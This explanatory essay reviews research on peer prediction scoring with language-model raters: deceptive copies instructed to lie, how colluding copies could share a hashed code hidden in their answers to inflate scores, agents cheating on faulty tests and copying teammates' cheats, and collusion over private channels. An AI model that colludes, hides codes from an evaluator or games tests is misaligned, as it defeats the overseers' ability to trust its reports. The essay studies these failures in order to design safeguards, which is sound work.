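The raters were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and differed only in their instructions. The honest copies answered normally, while the deceptive ones were told to give false but extremely convincing answers. The researchers used another prompt to remove caveats and any admission that an answer was false.

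The questions came from a set of 37,079 on 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers ran the test with one, two and three deceivers, using two experts. One was Mistral-7B, almost as large as the raters, and the other was SmolLM-360M, about a twentieth of their size.

The experiment compared scores in two ways. The comparison within a run tests whether the honest copies scored higher than the deceptive copies in the same crowd, which matters to an organiser who wants to rank answers or find liars. The counterfactual comparison tests whether one copy would have scored higher by switching between honesty and deception while the other copies stayed the same. This matters for training, which rewards a model for behaviour that scores higher.

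Comparing the copies' scores within a run can give a different result from comparing a copy's score with what it would get by switching sides. For example, an expert that detects only similarity might give a rater 0.69 for each peer of the same type and nothing for the others. With two honest and two deceptive copies, all four score 0.69 because each has one peer of its own type. But any copy that switched sides while the others stayed put would have two peers of its new type and score 1.39.

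The table shows which type of answer scored higher in each case:

| Deceivers out of four | If only similarity counted | Mistral-7B, within a run | SmolLM-360M, within a run | SmolLM-360M, after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| **2** | Tie | Deceptive | Honest | Honest |
| **3** | Deceptive | Deceptive | Mixed | Honest |

With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceivers scored lower than honest copies when they were a minority and higher once they made up half of the crowd. With SmolLM-360M, honest answers scored higher in most comparisons. The exception was the within-run comparison with three deceivers, where some of the curves relating scores to honesty showed higher scores for deception.

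Qiu and colleagues write that the smaller expert can still detect deception when most of the raters deceive. In a crowd of four, this can only refer to the case with three deceivers, where the within-run results were mixed. The evidence is stronger for their other conclusion, that a copy would still do better on average by being honest.

### What an ideal expert would do

The Mistral-7B result may look like the familiar rule that a dishonest majority wins, but an ideal expert would not produce it. Let HH be the average gain when one honest rater's answer helps predict another's, DD the gain between two deceivers, and HD the gain between an honest rater and a deceiver. For an ideal expert, HD is the same in both directions, as the two entries of −0.51 in the payment table illustrate. An honest rater's lead over a deceiver is then

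one deceiver: 2 × (HH − HD)

two deceivers: HH − DD

three deceivers: 2 × (HD − DD)

If a deceiver only distorts what it would otherwise have said, each distortion can remove shared information but not add any. HH is then at least as large as HD, and HD at least as large as DD, so honest raters never score lower than deceivers, even when outnumbered.

Deceivers can win only if the expert predicts badly or the lies have something in common that the honest answers lack. Both are plausible here. Copies of one model with the same instructions may invent the same false answer or argue for it in a similar style. The score covers the whole answer, including the reasoning, so both similar wording and similar conclusions affect it. Qiu and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations.

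### Why a weaker expert may work better

The difference between the two experts fits one of the paper's main findings, that peer prediction detects deception better when the expert is much weaker than the raters. The researchers compared peer prediction with asking a judge model to score each answer from 1 to 10. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the raters were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

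Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who hears an informant. A juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from the informant, so an honest informant earns little more than a dishonest one. A weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more damage.

This explains why the gap might shrink with a stronger expert, but not why it would reverse. In another of their tests, the scores from experts with 3 and 7 billion parameters were negatively correlated with whether answers were correct. The correlation was −0.16 for the larger expert and 0.19 for one with half a billion parameters. A judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24, higher than any of the peer prediction experts.

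The juror story also assumes that the answer being predicted is honest. If Bob is lying, another liar's answer may be more useful for predicting his than an honest answer would be. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a well-informed rater can help predict a less informed rater's answers, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But it isn't obvious that a model as small as SmolLM-360M could use a correct solution this way.

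The two experts came from different model families, so size may not explain why they differed. The paper's tests with one honest and one deceptive copy suggest that the family matters. When the raters were copies of Mistral-7B, the honest one scored higher on 77% of questions with Qwen2.5-7B as the expert, but on only 53% with Mistral-7B, which is about the same size and may simply be a poor expert. When the raters were copies of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the honest one scored higher on 81% of questions with Qwen2.5-7B as the expert.

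The theory also can't explain an advantage for the honest copy in these two-rater tests. If the organiser scores each rater only against the other, an ideal expert gives them equal scores, so any advantage must come from the way a real expert departs from the ideal.

Qiu and colleagues checked whether their method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. They used honest and deceptive versions of three different models, so the two sides were equal in number and varied in style. Weaker experts again did better. The same pattern appeared with a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to lie.

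### Recovering truthfulness through training

For the paper's other main result, the researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

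Only one of the four raters in this experiment was deceptive, the composition in which both experts favoured honesty, so the result doesn't show whether training would still work if half or more of the raters were deceptive. The counterfactual scores from SmolLM-360M suggest that it might, but the researchers did not train a model on such a crowd.

### Deceivers with a plan

The deceptive copies were a coalition only in the weak sense that they followed the same instructions. They had no joint plan for raising their scores, and the researchers did not train them to score higher.

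Deceivers could use a shared code to raise their scores. Suppose each ends its answer with the same 20-digit number, calculated by hashing the question, as in the plan that defeats multi-task mechanisms. Before the expert sees Alice's answer, it gives each digit of Bob's number a probability of about one in ten. If it has learned from earlier questions that their numbers always match, it can copy Alice's number and predict Bob's almost perfectly. Alice's score then rises by about 20 × log 10, or 46.

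Putting an agreed number in their answers has little effect on what colluders earn from honest raters, so even two colluders could profit, and the rest of their answers could be false. An organiser could delete strings of digits, but colluders could hide a code in their choice of words.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested something close to this in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. They inserted short markers, derived from a hash, into summaries of Reddit posts. The markers raised a score based on log-probability gains, and made it worse at distinguishing pairs of faithful summaries from pairs that included a bad one. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, its performance fell from 0.69 to 0.55.

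Their alternative, which asks a model only whether two answers seem to have the same source, fell from 0.77 to 0.71 in the same test. A yes-or-no answer limits how much a code can add to the score, but Robertson and Koyejo warn that colluders could still manipulate the ranking. Their guarantee covers only raters who distort their own signals without sharing any source of randomness, so it doesn't apply to raters who use this kind of code.

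In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse a score with the same formula as Qiu and colleagues' score. They prove that rewriting an answer without adding information can raise its expected score by at most twice the expert's error. But this error may be large for manipulated text unlike anything the expert normally sees. Their tests also change only the answer under evaluation, not the reference answer, so they don't cover two raters who change their answers together.

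An experiment that uses fixed instructions can also miss behaviour that develops over time. *PROVE* (2026) studies AI agents that check each other's work and learn from feedback. The agents drifted towards approving work without evidence, but only in later rounds, after they had received enough feedback. The deceptive copies of Llama-3.1-8B received no feedback on their scores.

Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models would probably be better at following a secret plan. They would also widen the gap between the raters and the expert, which should help the organiser if the expert-size effect holds for stronger models too.

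### Related training methods in 2026

Later work has used similar scores for training but has not repeated the test with one, two and three deceivers. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have three different small models answer a mathematics question in turn. They treat the last answer as the group's conclusion and measure how well each earlier answer predicts it. Models whose answers predict it poorly receive larger training updates. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the test, but none of the models was told to deceive.

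Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, come closer to studying copies that learn to raise their rewards. They wanted to stop models from changing their answers to agree with a user. For each true-or-false question, they drew 64 answers from one model and rewarded them with the Bayesian truth serum, which favours surprisingly common answers. In their main experiment, the share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%. On the same questions, only one of four other small models clearly improved.

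They prove that, in a large group, copies that all follow the same answering rule cannot earn more from their answers than honest copies do. Copies that reverse every answer earn the same as honest ones, as in the h/l example. The theorem assumes that each copy applies the rule independently, so it doesn't cover copies that use a shared code.

If every copy gives the same answer and predicts that the others will too, they all score zero. But because their scores are equal, training doesn't move the model away from that answer. While the copies are converging on it, the answer can even receive a bonus, because their predictions still underestimate how common it has become.

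In two training runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to almost everything. In one, the researchers had left out the part of the reward that keeps predictions accurate. The other trained Phi-3 with the full reward. For that run, the researchers went back to an earlier version of the model, which they chose by checking its answers against the correct ones.

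## Why copies of one model can act as a coalition without communicating

The deceptive copies of Llama-3.1-8B behaved alike because the researchers gave them the same instructions. Copies can also behave alike without being told to, for two reasons. First, they tend to make the same mistakes, even when each copy reports honestly. Second, they have the same weights, so if one copy works out that a certain way of reporting earns the highest reward, the others will probably reach the same conclusion. Neither effect requires the copies to exchange messages or money.

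### Shared errors raise pay but not accuracy

Suppose 40 of the 100 raters in Han and Tao's h/l example are copies that always see the same signal, and everyone reports honestly. The other 60 raters' signals are related to each other and to the copies' signal as in the original example.

Two copies always agree. Two thirds of the time they both say h and earn 0.92, and the rest of the time they both say l and earn 0.68, which averages 0.84. With the other raters, a copy earns the usual 0.627. Each copy has 39 fellow copies and 60 other peers, so it averages

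(39 × 0.84 + 60 × 0.627) / 99 = 0.711

The other raters still earn 0.627. The copies are no more accurate than anyone else, and they earn 13% more only because they agree with each other.

Multi-task scoring makes the difference larger. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two copies always match on the same item and match on different items with probability 0.556, so they score 0.444 with each other instead of 0.178. The 40 copies then average 0.283, 59% more than the other raters. The rule subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but the copies agree more often on the same item than on different ones.

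The organiser also learns less when some of the raters are copies. Suppose again that two thirds of the items are good, and that raters see h on 88% of the good items and 25% of the bad ones. With 100 independent raters, a majority almost never calls a bad item good. If 40 of the 100 are copies of one model, a majority does so for about 22% of the bad items, because when the copies make that mistake, enough of the other raters usually make it too.

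Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this kind of loss with a formula from survey statistics. It gives the number of independent raters who would be as informative as n raters with correlated errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if raters err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example, 780 of the 4,950 pairs of raters are pairs of copies, so ρ is about 0.16 if all the other pairs err independently. The formula then gives 6, so the average of all 100 reports is about as reliable as the average of six independent ones.

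### How often models make the same mistakes

In practice, copies of a model don't always give the same answer, because language models choose their words partly at random. This helps to expose guesses, since a model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked again. It doesn't expose systematic mistakes, because every answer comes from the same weights, as *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) notes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check product labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

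Models from different companies therefore share many mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on the 71-model leaderboard, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

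Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy also raised agreement by more than 5 points, so the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they err independently. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and it also accounts for the probability each model gave to every answer. The paper sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its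 group. Mistakes overlapped more among more capable models.

They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was right only 41% of the time on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Peer prediction can have the same bias when one model's report is the reference for another's, because a rater gains by sharing the reference model's mistakes.

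More recent models show even stronger correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of 400 questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By Kohli's formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

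These studies measure errors on questions with known answers. Some of the correlation arises because some questions are hard for everyone, an effect that also occurs among human raters. Kohli tried to separate out this effect by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the loss for a panel of nine models.

### When all the copies change together

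Sharing signals makes honest reporting more profitable for copies, so they need a larger group than the usual 28 before always saying h pays. Copies already earn 0.84 with each other by being honest, so always saying h adds only 0.08, compared with 0.293 for ordinary raters. With each of the other raters, they lose the usual 0.107. A group of k copies therefore profits if

0.08 × (k − 1) > 0.107 × (100 − k)

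which takes 58 copies. Shared signals also protect the multi-task score to some extent. A coalition that follows a hash label needs about 76% of a large crowd if its members are copies, compared with 36% if they are ordinary raters.

A copy that changes its report alone loses even more than an ordinary rater would. An ordinary rater who has seen l loses 0.32 by saying h, while one of 40 copies would lose 0.57 because the other 39 will all say l.

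The usual test for an equilibrium is whether one rater would gain by changing its report alone. This test may not describe the choice that copies of one model face. If the copies reason in exactly the same way from the same information, one cannot change its report while the others keep theirs. They can only all report l or all report h.

The table shows how much a copy that has seen l would gain or lose by saying h in each case, if the other raters are honest:

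| Copies among the 100 raters | One copy changes alone | All the copies change |
|---|---|---|
| **40** | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| **60** | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| **80** | −0.83 | +0.13 |
| **100** | −0.96 | +0.24 |

With 80 copies, a copy that lied alone would lose more than an agent that lied alone in an ordinary crowd. Yet every copy would earn more if they all lied than if they were all honest. Copies with an identical decision rule could also easily sustain the lie, because one copy can't return to honesty unless all the others do too.

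### How alike copies' decisions are

In practice, copies of a model don't all make the same choice. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete a task. Most of the 17 experiments used copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

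In one experiment, agents worked alone and saw no one else's work, but one sentence in their instructions explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group whose instructions lacked that sentence. That group's instructions also described a team, but in another experiment only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone without the sentence. One sentence was therefore enough to make many copies cheat independently. More than half still followed the rule, so the copies shared a tendency to cheat but did not all act on it.

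The copies became much more alike when they could see an accepted example. In a later experiment, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents who cheated rose from 44% to 96% after they saw one teammate's accepted cheat. The share rose from 9% to 86% among gpt-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% among gpt-5.6-terra agents. An organiser who publishes earlier reports and payments could have a similar effect on raters, just as the history in the candy game helped players settle on one claim.

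Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so different models can respond to the same situation in opposite ways. But Vaid notes another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference may depend on the task.

Each agent's code passed the tests whether or not the others cheated, so the agents were not colluding in the sense of taking a loss to benefit the group. The accepted example also showed them how to cheat. The experiments are evidence that copies respond alike to the same incentive, but did not test whether copies would recognise a plan that benefits them only if all of them follow it.

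Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *COLOSSEUM*. They had teams of agents divide up work such as software tasks, and gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they use it to collude. They ran this ten times with each of 19 models. A judge model rated the conversations an average of 0.51 points more collusive, on a scale from 0 to 5, when the private channel was available. But the two agents did not gain a detectable advantage over the rest of the team.

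One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain an advantage in a follow-up with 50 runs. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for its large effect in the first test. When they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, compared with 11 without that instruction.

The results suggest that copies don't automatically exploit a chance to collude. But most of the teams consisted entirely of copies of one model, so the two agents had no more in common with each other than with the agents they could have exploited. A group of copies among other kinds of raters would be a better test of the problem in the table.

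### Training changes every copy

Copies of one model share the same weights, so if training makes one copy's high-scoring answer more likely, every copy becomes more likely to give it. Qiu and colleagues argue that training on peer prediction scores should favour honesty because honesty is an equilibrium, which means no copy can gain by changing its strategy alone. But each training update changes all the copies, and an equilibrium doesn't rule out gains from changing together.

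Training may still not find the plan with the highest joint score. A common method is to sample several answers, score each one against the others and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose all 100 raters are copies that have seen l. If one sampled answer is h and the rest are l, the h answer scores 0.96 less than l would have, so training makes h less likely. The copies stay honest even though each would score 0.24 more if they all said h.

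Training is more of a problem for questions on which the model is unsure. Suppose it gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time and a third answer 20% of the time. If the reward is the chance that another sample agrees, the three answers earn 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the average reward across samples is 0.365. Training favors answers that earn more than average, so the wrong answer that earns 0.45 becomes more common and the correct answer, which earns 0.35, becomes less common.

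*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves that this kind of training almost always ends with the answer that was most common at the start, unless something keeps the answers varied. Its equations are a form of the replicator dynamics that Shnayder and colleagues used to simulate crowds. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar proof for majority-vote rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which long training on rewards computed from a model's own outputs made its performance collapse.

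These methods reward agreement directly, so their results don't carry over to every peer prediction rule. They can also work well for a time. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared the first updates from majority-vote rewards with those from correct answers and found that they changed the model in nearly the same direction (0.997 on a measure where 1 means the same direction). As training continued with another model, it mainly learned to give its existing majority answer more consistently, and the majority answer became no more accurate.

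Developers can add a reward for variety, which Hwang and Hwang show works best early in training. With ten possible answers, a pull towards equal probabilities has to be nearly three times as strong once one answer has half the probability as when all ten are equally likely. On a set of mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the model's samples, but single answers were less accurate than after training without it. A reward that treats all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer the majority.

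### Counting copies as one rater

The most direct remedy is to stop scoring copies against each other. If the organiser compares the 40 copies only with the other 60 raters, each copy earns 0.627 for honest reports and 0.52 for always saying h. Lying together then earns less than honest reporting however many copies there are, as long as the other raters are honest and their errors are independent of the copies' errors.

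The organiser should also count the 40 copies' reports as one when combining the results. This leaves 61 independent reports, whereas giving all 100 equal weight made them worth only about six independent ones. The organiser could pay for only one of the 40 identical observations to avoid wasting money on the rest.

She can do this only if she knows which raters are copies. Someone who runs 40 copies through separate accounts has a reason to hide it, because each copy earns 0.711 instead of 0.627. Giving the copies different prompts may hide the connection without making their errors much more independent. Kohli varied the wording of the prompt, the order of the possible answers and the amount of randomness, and the nine models were still worth about 2.2 votes. Asking them to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.9.

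### Where one family ends and another begins

A model's name and developer don't reliably show which other models share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which makes sense because one was based on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An organiser who relied on company names would treat these two models as independent raters.

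Judges trained from the same model can still make errors that are only moderately correlated. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with the same method, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39. That was higher than the average of 0.24 between different models in the same comparison, but lower than the correlation between the leading models from three different companies.

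Measuring shared errors is therefore better than relying on labels. The organiser can give all the models some questions with known answers and group the models that make the same mistakes. The groups may differ by subject, so she needs to choose questions similar to the ones she wants answered.

### Other model families and human raters

Taking reference reports from another model family helps if that family makes different errors from the model being scored. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this by having several models choose among 12 answers that Qwen3-235B had written to each problem. Choosing the answer by agreement across models worked best on every test that still left room for improvement. A model that scored its own answers did little or no better than a simple majority vote.

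But the best models from different companies may still be too similar. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs contained models from two different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's value from 2.2 votes to 1.9.

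A weaker model may be a more useful reference. The correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight ones was only 0.07, and adding five of these weaker models to six leading ones raised the panel's value from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. A less accurate reference report reduces what a rater gains from honesty, but the organiser can compensate by scaling up the payments. More independence doesn't always improve the final answer. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three.

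People's errors are more independent than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. For this estimate, Kohli treats the human annotators as interchangeable. The result may not apply to technical questions with an objective answer, because the correct answer here was whatever most of 100 people had said.

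Human raters also have a reason to copy the model. In the h/l example, a person who pastes in the model's answer without looking at the item earns 0.713, compared with 0.627 for her own honest report, and saves effort. Scoring people only against other people would remove this gain at first, but the gain would return if many of them used the same model.

### Checking some answers

Comparing raters with each other can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. To find one, the organiser needs some answers from a source she trusts. If 40 copies always give the same report, checking one copy's report against a trusted answer checks all 40. If she also pays a fixed amount for unchecked reports, the copies earn nothing extra by agreeing with each other.

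She can also use a small trusted sample to decide how to combine the remaining reports. Hossain and colleagues used 100 checked examples to choose between a simple majority vote and methods that give less weight to judges with similar errors. They chose the simple majority on all eight sets of factual questions. Kohli likewise found that more complex voting methods recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Checked answers are therefore more useful for finding shared mistakes than for correcting the vote afterwards.

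The organiser also has to be careful about what she shows the copies after a check. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the cheating from spreading. Keeping individual reports private would remove one way for copies to learn from each other, but they would still share the same weights and payment rule.
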